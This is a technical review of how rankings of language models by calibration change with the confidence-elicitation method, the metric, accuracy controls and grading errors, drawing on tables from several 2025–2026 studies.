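The probe's mean confidence equals the model's accuracy on the training questions, even if the activations carry no information about correctness. In that case, the weights would be close to zero and every answer would get a score near the average accuracy, which is enough for a low ECE on similar questions.

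Comparing one model's probe with another model's stated confidence compares a trained system with an untrained one. A fairer test uses the probe's training labels to recalibrate stated confidence too. Yang and colleagues did this with isotonic regression, scoring each question against the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. For the open model Olmo-3-7B on TriviaQA, recalibration cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.322 to 0.038, compared with 0.031 for the probe. So nearly all of the probe's apparent advantage in ECE came from the labels.

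The probe's scores tracked the share of correct answers more closely than stated confidence did. The rank correlation was 0.64 for the probe and 0.34 for stated confidence, with or without recalibration. But for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, recalibrated stated confidence had a Brier score at least as good as the probe's on all seven datasets.

The choice of training questions can even reverse a ranking of models. Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on different datasets and tested each one on MMLU. The figures are Brier scores, again measured against the share of sampled answers that were right:

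| Probe trained on | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| TriviaQA | 0.121 | 0.126 | 0.107 |
| GSM8K | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.133 |
| SimpleQA | 0.319 | 0.396 | 0.728 |

With a probe trained on trivia, gpt-oss-20b has the best score of the three. With one trained on school mathematics, it has the worst. The models, their accuracy and the test questions are the same in both rows, so only the probe's training can explain the change. (Three other training sets also put gpt-oss-20b first.)

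The SimpleQA row shows one way this happens. The three models got only 2% to 4% of those questions right, so a probe could do well in training by giving almost every answer a very low score. On MMLU, where gpt-oss-20b is right 84% of the time, giving every answer a score of 4% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.75, only slightly worse than the probe's 0.728.

Probes transfer more easily between similar tasks. In Yang and colleagues' tests, probes trained on one set of mathematics problems usually worked tolerably on another. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on GSM8K separated their two classes almost as well on the harder MATH-500. Their calibration was less stable on MATH-500, and ECE spiked erratically from layer to layer.

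Design choices that barely affect AUROC can greatly affect calibration. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, AUROC was close to 1 at most layers, but ECE was high in the lower layers and much lower in the middle ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares ways of combining the activations of many tokens into one input for the probe. Probes that weighted the tokens by learned attention were persistently overconfident. Probes based on the covariance of the activations separated right from wrong forecasts equally well but were far better calibrated. An evaluator who used the first design for one model and the second for another could therefore find a difference in calibration caused by the probes, not the models.

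### Comparing models with the same probe design

Defenders of probes can reply that an evaluator could train the same probe design on the same questions, with the same number of labels, for every model. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this. It compares probe designs using 600 training and 400 test examples per subject for each of five open models. Logistic regression was the best calibrated design for predicting correctness, and larger probe networks did worse in every subject, probably because they overfitted so few examples. This approach works only for open models, because closed APIs don't return activations.

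It is hard to train two models' probes equally, though. If one model is right 95% of the time and the other 50%, 600 labels for each will include about 30 wrong answers from the first and 300 from the second, so the first probe has far fewer errors to learn from. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer examples, so a ranking of models based on 160 labels might change with 2,560.

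Giving every model the same tuning procedure seems more reasonable than giving every probe the same settings. Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each model and dataset, and the best values ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01. A single fixed rate would have favoured whichever model it suited.

The budget should also include training without correctness labels, because two predictors given 1,000 labels each could have had very different amounts of training. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) first trained a predictor on agreement among the model's sampled answers, then corrected it with 1,000 correctness labels. It reached about 98% of the performance of training on more than 560,000 labels. They also added small trainable modules inside the model, so their predictor is more than a probe.

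A ranking made with equal care for each model would measure how well a probe trained with a given procedure can predict from a model's activations whether its answers are correct. That is useful to a developer choosing an open model to build an error detector on. Users would learn little from it about whether they can trust the percentages the model writes.

ECE on familiar questions would be a poor basis for such a ranking, because training pushes it towards zero for every model. On TriviaQA, the ECEs of Yang and colleagues' three probes all fell between 0.028 and 0.031. AUROC, or the Brier score on datasets left out of training, would separate the models better. An evaluator should also repeat the comparison with several training sets and subtract the performance of a classifier that sees only the question's text. Otherwise a model could come first only because its hard questions are easy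 to recognize.

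## Whether changing the method changes which model looks better calibrated

Changing the elicitation method can reverse a ranking only if it affects some models more than others. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that either token or stated confidence can be better calibrated, depending on the model. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, however, switching from token to stated confidence raised ECE on African-language questions for six of the seven models, and an effect that widespread could leave much of a ranking unchanged. Studies of two to five models have found ranking reversals, but a larger set of results can also show when to expect them.

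### Four models of nearly equal accuracy

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. A single prompt instructed each model to give a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and to hedge its wording if it was unsure. The study took three scores from each reply. Stated confidence was the number the model gave, and token confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response. For the third score, judged hedging, Llama 4 Maverick estimated how sure the reply sounded with the number removed. All three scores describe the same answer, so differences between them can't come from differences in the answers.

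Accuracy affects ECE, so the most useful comparisons are between models about equally accurate. Six models each answered between 77.4% and 79.1% of the questions correctly. Two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's chat model, have no token scores, which leaves four to compare.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, token | ECE, hedging | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
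| Grok-3 | 77.4% | 0.081 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.703 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.7% | 0.131 | 0.158 | 0.122 | 0.727 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.684 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 0.177 | 0.091 | 0.162 | 0.721 | 0.707 |

Grok-3 has the lowest ECE by stated confidence and the highest by token confidence. Five of the six pairs of models change order between the two methods. The exception is GPT-4.1 and Gemini, which have nearly the same ECE by stated confidence. Judged hedging ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of token confidence, although Maverick judged its own replies as well as the other models'.

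The table has no confidence intervals, but with roughly 10,000 usable answers per model, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 0.004. In four of the five reversals, each model leads by at least 0.045 under the method that favors it, far more than sampling error would produce. The fifth, between Grok-3 and Maverick, depends on a difference of 0.006 in token ECE and could be noise.

Three of the six pairs of models change order by AUROC when token confidence is used instead of stated confidence. All three include Gemini, which ranks last by stated confidence and first by token confidence. The clearest reversal is with GPT-4.1, which leads Gemini by 0.027 on stated confidence and trails it by 0.023 on token confidence. In each of the other two pairs, the lead is 0.006 or less under at least one method.

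### Where the methods agree

The same study also contains strong evidence on the other side. It scored seven of Alibaba's Qwen3 models by five methods, adding two based on ten extra samples per question. One is the share of samples that match the original answer, and the other is the share that back the most common answer. These are the ECEs:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | Stated | Token | Hedging | Agreement with the answer | Majority share |
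|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.579 | 0.356 | 0.334 | 0.401 |
| 1.7B | 39.9% | 0.499 | 0.539 | 0.337 | 0.299 | 0.354 |
| 4B | 52.9% | 0.370 | 0.418 | 0.328 | 0.258 | 0.294 |
| 8B | 58.7% | 0.320 | 0.363 | 0.299 | 0.226 | 0.252 |
| 14B | 63.2% | 0.266 | 0.292 | 0.247 | 0.178 | 0.203 |
| 30B | 66.2% | 0.264 | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.155 | 0.174 |
| 32B | 69.7% | 0.228 | 0.149 | 0.218 | 0.082 | 0.101 |

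All five methods rank the seven models in the same order, which is also the order of their accuracy. Accuracy plus stated ECE comes to between 0.90 and 0.93 in every row. For a model that is overconfident at every level, this sum equals its mean confidence, so all seven models apparently stated about 90% confidence on average, regardless of their accuracy, and so ranking them by ECE gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

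The methods no longer agree under AUROC. Judged hedging ranks the 1.7B model first, at 0.778, and the 32B model last, at 0.705. Agreement with the answer ranks the 32B model first, at 0.817, and the 0.6B model last, at 0.628. These two methods rank 16 of the 21 model pairs differently. The study attributes the small models' good results on hedging to replies that ignored the instructions. The judge gave such replies low confidence, and many of them were wrong.

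These results may mean that methods agree on which model has the lower ECE when the models differ widely in accuracy, and disagree when accuracies are closer. The study's full table allows a broader test on 78 pairs, formed from the 13 commercial models from Google, OpenAI and xAI that have both stated and token scores.

| Difference in accuracy | Pairs | Order changes by ECE | Order changes by AUROC |
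|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points or less | 26 | 12 (46%) | 8 (31%) |
| More than 5 points | 52 | 4 (8%) | 13 (25%) |

The ECE results fit this reading well. Reversals are common between models of similar accuracy and rare otherwise, and none occurs where accuracy differs by more than 10.3 points. Differences in accuracy matter much less for AUROC. The pairs are not independent, since each model appears in twelve of them. Three of the four models in the first table are also among the 13.

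Four Qwen3 models running in reasoning mode (8B, 14B, 30B and 32B) answered 82.9% to 86.1% of the questions correctly. In four of the six pairs of these models, changing the method changes which model looks better calibrated. For example, the 8B and 32B models have nearly the same accuracy (84.0% and 84.1%), but the 8B model has the lower ECE by stated confidence (0.073 against 0.099), while the 32B model has the lower ECE by token confidence (0.042 against 0.072).

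Models with similar accuracy do not always switch places when the method changes. Without reasoning, the 14B, 30B and 32B models differ in accuracy by only three or four points from one size to the next, yet their calibration ranking is the same under every method.

Even when two models differ widely in accuracy, the method can change which one looks better calibrated. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was right 91.5% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite 72.3%. Phi-4-reasoning has the lower expected calibration error (ECE) by stated confidence (0.075 against 0.207) but the higher one by token confidence (0.219 against 0.138). Overconfidence can contribute at most 0.085 to the ECE of a model that is wrong on 8.5% of questions, so most of Phi-4-reasoning's ECE by token confidence must come from scores that are too low. Higher accuracy lowers ECE only while a model is overconfident.

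Some models look well calibrated by every method. For example, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, with an accuracy of 88.0%, has the lowest ECE by stated confidence (0.025) and judged hedging (0.015), and the second lowest by token confidence (0.048).

### The same models with and without post-training

The most consistent reversal in the table is between versions of the same model before and after post-training. Six Qwen3 sizes appear in both versions. Each cell below gives the figure before post-training, then the figure after.

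| Size | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 27.5% / 24.8% | 0.711 / 0.663 | 0.546 / 0.579 |
| 1.7B | 37.4% / 39.9% | 0.539 / 0.499 | 0.435 / 0.539 |
| 4B | 52.6% / 52.9% | 0.403 / 0.370 | 0.324 / 0.418 |
| 8B | 55.6% / 58.7% | 0.359 / 0.320 | 0.310 / 0.363 |
| 14B | 59.3% / 63.2% | 0.335 / 0.266 | 0.270 / 0.292 |
| 30B | 60.4% / 66.2% | 0.324 / 0.264 | 0.253 / 0.269 |

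At every size, the post-trained model is better calibrated by stated confidence and worse by token confidence. Differences in accuracy can't explain this, particularly at 4B, where the two versions are 0.3 points apart. The paper's text describes post-training as improving ECE by all three methods, but its table shows that ECE got worse for token confidence. This matches the GPT-4 result, in which post-training worsened the calibration of token probabilities. Token AUROC still rose at five of the six sizes, so token confidence usually became better at separating right answers from wrong ones even though its calibration got worse.

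The text and the table are also inconsistent about GPT-4.1. In the text, it is listed among accurate models with poor token calibration, but its token ECE of 0.074 is one of the lowest in the table. This may be a mix-up between methods, since the same passage also discusses judged hedging, where GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.166. If the error is instead in the table's token figure, the two large reversals involving GPT-4.1 are in doubt, but those between Gemini and the other two models remain.

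The token score covers the explanation as well as the answer, so a score computed from the answer letter alone might rank the models differently. The study also dropped 17% of replies on average because it could not extract an answer or a confidence score. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models compare.

### Three open models and four methods

Yang and colleagues, who found that the choice of training questions for a probe could reverse a ranking, also compared probes with the other methods. As with the probes, they measured every score against the share of sampled answers that were right, so the scores are about questions, not particular answers. Their version of P(True) asks whether the model is able to answer the question, without showing it an answer. These are the Brier scores on TriviaQA, where the three models' accuracies were 48.8%,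 60.4% and 65.1%:

| Method | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 | gpt-oss, Qwen, Olmo |
| P(True) | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.244 | Olmo, gpt-oss, Qwen |
| Sample agreement, 20 answers | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.141 | Olmo, Qwen, gpt-oss |
| Probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 | gpt-oss, Olmo, Qwen |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.081 | gpt-oss, Qwen, Olmo |
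| P(True), recalibrated | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.142 | gpt-oss, Qwen, Olmo |

Without recalibration, the four methods rank the models in four different orders. The probe scores are too close together for their order to mean much, but the disagreement between stated confidence and P(True) is large. Olmo is 0.151 worse than gpt-oss by stated confidence and 0.074 better by P(True).

These two methods order the models the same way once their scores are recalibrated with isotonic regression, fitted on separate training questions. This holds on all seven of Yang and colleagues' datasets, whereas the raw scores from the two methods order the models differently on five. Much of the reversal therefore comes from the overall level of the scores. Recalibration reduced the ECE of Qwen's P(True) scores on TriviaQA, for example, from 0.378 to 0.034.

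But the models still rank differently under the two methods on how well their scores pick out the questions they can answer. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the share of right answers was 0.67 for gpt-oss, about twice as high as for the other two models. With P(True), gpt-oss had the lowest correlation, at 0.26, compared with 0.39 for Olmo and 0.48 for Qwen. Isotonic regression barely changed these figures.

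The recalibrated Brier scores can agree despite this because they also reflect how much each model's success rate varies from question to question. If an evaluator used the model's average accuracy as its confidence on every question, the Brier score would equal the variance of the model's success rates. A model whose success rate varies little can therefore get a good score even if its confidence is uninformative. That may be why, with P(True), gpt-oss has a slightly better recalibrated score than Qwen although gpt-oss's confidence tracks success less closely.

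Variation within a question matters too. Let $\mu_i$ be the chance that a model answers question $i$ correctly. Yang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{expected Brier against single answers} = \text{Brier against } \mu_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mu_i(1-\mu_i).$$

The last term is the same for every method applied to one model, so it can't affect which method is best for that model. But it differs between models. Based on Yang and colleagues' results, it is about 0.107 for gpt-oss and 0.052 for Qwen on AIME, the mathematics competition. Adding it to the recalibrated P(True) scores would put Qwen ahead of gpt-oss (0.143 against 0.192), while gpt-oss would still be ahead on stated confidence (0.161 against 0.185). The two methods would then rank the models differently again, although the AIME test set has only 90 questions.

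Lowering the sampling temperature also disturbs the agreement between methods after recalibration. Yang and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA comparison at half and a quarter of each model's recommended temperature. Without recalibration, stated confidence and P(True) still ranked the models in opposite orders at both temperatures. Recalibration made the disagreement much smaller, but the two methods no longer gave the same order at either temperature. At the lowest setting, Olmo led Qwen by 0.004 on stated confidence and trailed by 0.014 on P(True), compared with a lead of 0.147 on P(True) without recalibration.

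### Newer models

Two later studies extend the comparison. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, concentrated on hedging. They collected people's ratings of how confident hedged sentences sounded, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. On held-out sentences, its mean squared error was 51 on a 0–100 scale, compared with 183 when they asked GPT-5 to do the same job. They then used it to score hedging under an ordinary prompt and under one that told the model to hedge if it was uncertain. The results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on SimpleQA differ sharply:

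| Method | GPT-5: ECE | Claude Sonnet 4: ECE | GPT-5: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.431 | 0.495 | 0.723 | 0.492 |
| Hedging, ordinary prompt | 0.471 | 0.542 | 0.504 | 0.616 |
| Hedging, told to hedge | 0.467 | 0.196 | 0.528 | 0.818 |

GPT-5 looks better on both ECE and AUROC when the models state their confidence as a number, and Claude looks much better on both when they are told to hedge. Under the ordinary prompt, which model looks better depends on the measure. The instruction to hedge barely changed GPT-5's results but cut Claude's ECE by almost two-thirds. Part of that drop may come from a change in which questions were counted. Tao and colleagues excluded declined questions from ECE, and a prompt about uncertainty can make a model decline more often. For AUROC, they counted a declined question as an answer with zero confidence.

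Among the eleven models with results on SimpleQA, 15 of the 55 pairs change order by ECE when confidence is measured from prompted hedging instead of the stated number. These comparisons do not control for accuracy.

Three open models in the study have scores from six methods: the two kinds of hedging, stated numbers, P(True), token probabilities and semantic uncertainty, which is based on repeated answers. The two larger models are Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-235B had the lower ECE on SimpleQA by all six methods, but gpt-oss-120b had the lower ECE on Natural Questions by five of them. So for this pair, changing the questions reversed the order more consistently than changing the method did.

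*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared sample agreement with stated confidence for eight models on 200 SimpleQA questions. It measured calibration error as the root mean square of the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, so large gaps count for more than in ECE.

| Model | Error, sample agreement | Error, stated confidence |
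|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.207 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.271 | 0.638 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.318 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.364 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.365 | 0.431 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.400 | 0.074 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.480 | 0.944 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.507 | 0.944 |

The near-perfect figures for the two smallest Llama models are misleading. Neither answered any question correctly, so each could get a calibration error of zero just by stating zero confidence. Without these two models, four of the remaining 15 pairs change order when the method changes. In the largest reversal, Qwen3-14B leads Llama 3.3 70B by 0.158 on sample agreement but trails it by 0.375 on stated confidence.

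Matta and colleagues write in one part of their appendix that each model states its own confidence, but their list of settings names a single judge model, Qwen3-30B, for that step. If the judge supplied the numbers, the stated-confidence column does not measure the models' own stated confidence.

None of these comparisons includes the newest closed models, and many of them would be hard to test with token confidence. Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro do not return token probabilities, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested closed models in three runs each and reports a mean ECE of 0.067 for GPT-5, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The standard deviation between runs was 0.009 to 0.019, so another run of the same method could rank the three differently.

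## Whether accuracy, metrics or dropped answers explain the reversals

An evaluator has to rule out other causes before attributing a reversal to the elicitation method. The most serious is accuracy, because ECE and the Brier score both tend to improve when a model is right more often.

A difference in accuracy can produce a reversal between methods. Suppose models A and B both state 95% confidence and have a token confidence of 0.60 for every answer, but A is right 80% of the time and B 70%. A has the lower ECE when measured by stated confidence (0.15 against 0.25), but B has the lower ECE when measured by token confidence (0.10 against 0.20). The ranking reverses because the stated scores are above both models' accuracies and the token scores are below them, so A's higher accuracy puts it closer to the stated scores and further from the token scores.

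### The case that accuracy drives the rankings

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (June 2026) makes this case most fully. In it, Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one that compared probes with other methods) propose a set of controls called accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE). They tested 14 configurations of open models on five datasets, using stated confidence, P(True) and sample agreement. They compared the configurations in eight pairs, three of a small model with a large one and five of the same model at two levels of reasoning.

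Across the 40 combinations of pair and dataset, the difference in accuracy had a correlation of −0.67 with the difference in ECE (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). Models with a larger lead in accuracy also tended to have a larger lead in calibration.

A short derivation shows why. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy, $\mu_1$ its mean confidence when it is right and $\mu_0$ its mean confidence when it is wrong. If the model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, which simplifies to

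$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,[1 - (\mu_1 - \mu_0)].$$

With $\mu_1 = 0.9$ and $\mu_0 = 0.8$, each ten-point increase in accuracy lowers ECE by 0.09, even though the model's confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones does not change.

ACE controls for accuracy in three ways. Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Distribution alignment keeps all the questions but reweights the more accurate model's answers so that its weighted accuracy matches the other model's. Candidate alignment pools the two models' answers to each question and has both models score every answer in the pool.

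Suppose two models always give a confidence of 0.9, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their raw ECEs are 0.1 and 0.3. To bring the first model's accuracy down to 60%, ACE gives each right answer a weight of 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, and each wrong answer a weight of 0.40/0.20, or 2. Out of 100 answers, the 80 right ones now count as 60 and the 20 wrong ones as 40. The first model's ECE rises to 0.3, the same as the second's.

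The study's eight model pairs, five datasets, three elicitation methods, two measures (ECE and the Brier score) and three controls give 720 comparisons. In 265 of them, the model that looked better calibrated before the control looked worse after it. Yang and colleagues drew 2,000 bootstrap samples of the questions, resampling both models' results together, and 122 of the 265 reversals appeared in at least 95% of the samples.

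All of these reversals come from controlling for accuracy while keeping the elicitation method the same, so they are not evidence that changing the method changes the ranking. The method does affect which control reverses the raw ECE ranking. For stated confidence, the most common reversals appeared under both instance and distribution alignment (35% of cases). For sample agreement, the most common appeared only with the shared pool of answers (also 35%). Reversals under P(True) were more scattered, with 22.5% coming from reweighting alone and 20% from the shared pool alone.

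### The trouble with matching on correctness

Reweighting gives the right result when two models assign confidence identically, but it can mislead when a model's confidence is accurate. A model that always gives 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Applying the same weights, 0.75 and 2, lowers its accuracy to 60% but leaves its confidence at 0.8, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.2. A second model that always gives 0.6 and is right 60% of the time keeps its ECE of 0 and appears better calibrated, although both models are perfectly calibrated. If the evaluator instead reweighted the second model to 80% accuracy, its ECE would be 0.2 and the first model would appear better calibrated.

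The reweighting changes the share of answers that are correct without changing the model's confidence in each answer. If the questions had really been harder, a well-calibrated model would have lowered its scores. The reweighting therefore depends on an assumption, listed in an appendix to the ACE paper, that the distributions of confidence for right answers and for wrong answers each stay comparable when accuracy shifts. A calibrated model generally doesn't meet that assumption.

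The size of the artificial penalty follows from the same algebra as before. When ACE reweights a perfectly calibrated model from accuracy $a_A$ down to $a_B$, its ECE becomes

$$(a_A - a_B)\,[1 - (\mu_1 - \mu_0)].$$

The penalty equals the whole accuracy gap if the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all, and it shrinks as the separation improves. The reweighted ECE therefore reflects both calibration and this separation, which AUROC measures.

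Differences in accuracy could account for some of the reported reversals. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 71.7%. Using stated confidence, the larger model had a lower raw ECE than the smaller one (0.206 against 0.328) but a higher ECE after reweighting (0.400 against 0.328). A perfectly calibrated model with the larger model's accuracy could have an ECE as high as 0.303 after the same reweighting, so most of the larger model's 0.400 could result from its higher accuracy.

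Instance alignment has a similar problem. The two perfectly calibrated models in the earlier example have constant scores of 0.8 and 0.6. If the weaker model's right answers are all on questions that the stronger one also gets right, then out of 100 questions, both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 20. On those 80 questions, each model's accuracy is 75%, so the stronger model has an ECE of 0.05 and the weaker one 0.15. Instance alignment therefore makes the stronger model look better calibrated, while reweighting makes the weaker one look better, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

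ACE still shows convincingly that raw ECE gaps between models of different accuracy are hard to interpret. It can also answer a narrower question that matters for safety, namely how confident each model is when both are wrong. But when ACE reverses a ranking, the model it favours is not necessarily better calibrated.

An evaluator can instead match on the difficulty of the questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* does this to compare languages. Token confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in 16 African languages, where accuracy was about half as high. The choice of control greatly affected how much of this gap remained. Discarding correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched did not change the gap, because AUROC depends only on how confidence is distributed among right answers and among wrong ones. Discarding the easiest English questions until the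 accuracies matched closed it almost completely. Comparing the languages at equal levels of English difficulty, measured by how often other models erred, left 54% to 91% of the gap.

ECE was even less stable. It was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English when the study used every English question, but 0.09 lower when it used only the hard ones. Difficulty matching is also an imperfect control, because African-language accuracy was still lower at almost every level of English difficulty. The results therefore don't show whether the remaining gap came from weaker confidence or from questions that were harder for the models in those languages.

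### Whether accuracy explains changes between methods

ACE reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies were within ten points. But among the 13 commercial models described earlier, method reversals, meaning changes in ECE order between stated and token confidence, were most common when accuracies were within five points. The clearest method reversals occurred among four models with accuracies between 77.4% and 79.1%, so differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain them.

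The ACE paper's appendix also allows a direct test, because it lists every score under every method. These are the ECEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 models, of which the larger is 17 to 19 points more accurate on both datasets:

| Dataset and method | Raw: 8B | Raw: 70B | Reweighted: 8B | Reweighted: 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, stated confidence | 0.507 | 0.329 | 0.472 | 0.519 |
| FreshQA, P(True) | 0.398 | 0.360 | 0.442 | 0.624 |
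| FreshQA, sample agreement | 0.141 | 0.235 | 0.141 | 0.184 |
| TriviaQA, stated confidence | 0.299 | 0.189 | 0.299 | 0.295 |
| TriviaQA, P(True) | 0.250 | 0.156 | 0.250 | 0.298 |
| TriviaQA, sample agreement | 0.194 | 0.170 | 0.194 | 0.118 |

Controlling for accuracy by reweighting can either remove a reversal between methods or create one. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions whose answers can change over time, the methods disagree about which model looks better calibrated before the reweighting and agree after it. The opposite happens on TriviaQA.

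Six of the pairs have usable appendix scores for all five datasets, giving 30 cases. The three methods disagree about which model has the lower ECE in 20 cases before reweighting and 16 after. Some of these disagreements are tiny, but even if we count only cases where each model leads by at least 0.02 under some method, there are 13 before reweighting and 14 after. If accuracy were the main cause of the disagreements, the count after reweighting should be much smaller.

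These counts are approximate. The reweighting should change only the more accurate model's scores, but it also changes a few of the other models' scores and fails to change some scores that it should. The objection to matching on correctness also applies to the reweighted figures.

*ConfidenceBench* provides simpler evidence that accuracy is not the full explanation. It ranked 15 models by the Brier score of their stated confidence on 200 questions. The Brier score rewards accuracy, but the most accurate model did not come first, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated-random baseline.

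### Measures that disagree

Some reversals come from the choice of metric and would appear even if every evaluator elicited confidence in the same way. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), five models answered questions about tables and stated their confidence. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same ECE (0.234 and 0.235), but their AUROCs were 0.522 and 0.812. An evaluator looking only at ECE would rate the two models about equal, although only Gemini's stated confidence helps much in finding wrong answers. Gemini also had the better Brier score (0.182 against 0.234). GPT-4o's Brier score equals its ECE, as it would if the model had stated 100% confidence for nearly every answer.

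The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three elicitation methods on the same 842 questions, pooled across several small Qwen2.5 models.

| Method | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.171 |
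| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.152 |
| Sample agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score, and sample agreement has the reverse ranking. Only 28% of the answers were right, and the recalibrated stated scores mostly stayed close to that figure, which keeps ECE low but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table also shows that the ECE lead of stated confidence over the probe shrinks from 0.013 with 15 bins to about 0.001 with 10. These results compare methods, but ECE and the Brier score can also rank two models differently if one gives every answer about the same score.

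Repeated values cause a less obvious problem. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B stated only eight distinct confidence values when labelling film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. More than half of its scores were exactly 95%. They evaluated the scores by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accuracy changes as the system rejects more of its least confident answers.

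With so few distinct scores, the curve has only a few real points, and the evaluator has to decide how to connect them. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and gives every answer the same score. The system can only keep all the answers, with an accuracy of 0.8, or reject them all, where the convention sets accuracy to 1. Joining these two points with a straight line gives an area of 0.9, because the line includes accuracies between 0.8 and 1 that no threshold can produce. Stepwise interpolation, which holds accuracy at 0.8 until a real threshold changes it, gives an area of 0.8.

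The choice had a large effect on Qwen3-32B's results, averaged over four classification datasets:

| Method | Area, straight lines | Area, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement, four samples | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Two guesses with stated probabilities | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Stated confidence, averaged over samples | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
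| Token confidence | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

Sample agreement went from best to worst. Token confidence kept the same area because its scores rarely repeat. The study compares methods within a model, but a ranking of models could go wrong in the same way, since some models repeat themselves more than others.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried a remedy for models that return token probabilities. They replaced each written digit with the average of the possible digits, weighted by probability. This increased the number of distinct confidence values on SST-2 from eight to 630 and let the system reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Averaged over the four datasets, ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234, so ECE alone would not have shown the improvement.

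### Errors in grading

Every measure of calibration relies on someone's verdict of right or wrong, and a grader may be harsher on one model than another. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, applied signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for separating an observer's sensitivity from its bias, to the token confidence of four open models. He used 224,000 answers to trivia and search questions. Alongside AUROC, he measured how much of the uncertainty about correctness the confidence score removes:

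$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\, \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The numerator is the information that confidence provides about correctness, and the denominator is the total uncertainty about correctness. The ratio is 0 if confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right.

The first versions of the paper, from March 2026 onwards, used an automatic scorer that often failed when the right answer sat inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of the answers by one model that people judged correct, but only 26% of another's. A version dated July 30 cuts this bias by about half. These are the results on TriviaQA before and after the correction:

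| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before post-training | 0.428 → 0.478 | 0.839 → 0.847 | 0.292 → 0.300 |
| Llama 3 8B, after post-training | 0.543 → 0.584 | 0.831 → 0.833 | 0.276 → 0.263 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.427 → 0.560 | 0.855 → 0.792 | 0.328 → 0.206 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.600 → 0.627 | 0.747 → 0.760 | 0.143 → 0.151 |

Mistral fell from first to third on both measures of confidence only because the scorer had marked many of its longer answers wrong. The new measure and AUROC rank the four models identically on both datasets, so the ranking changed here because of the change in grader, not the change in measure.

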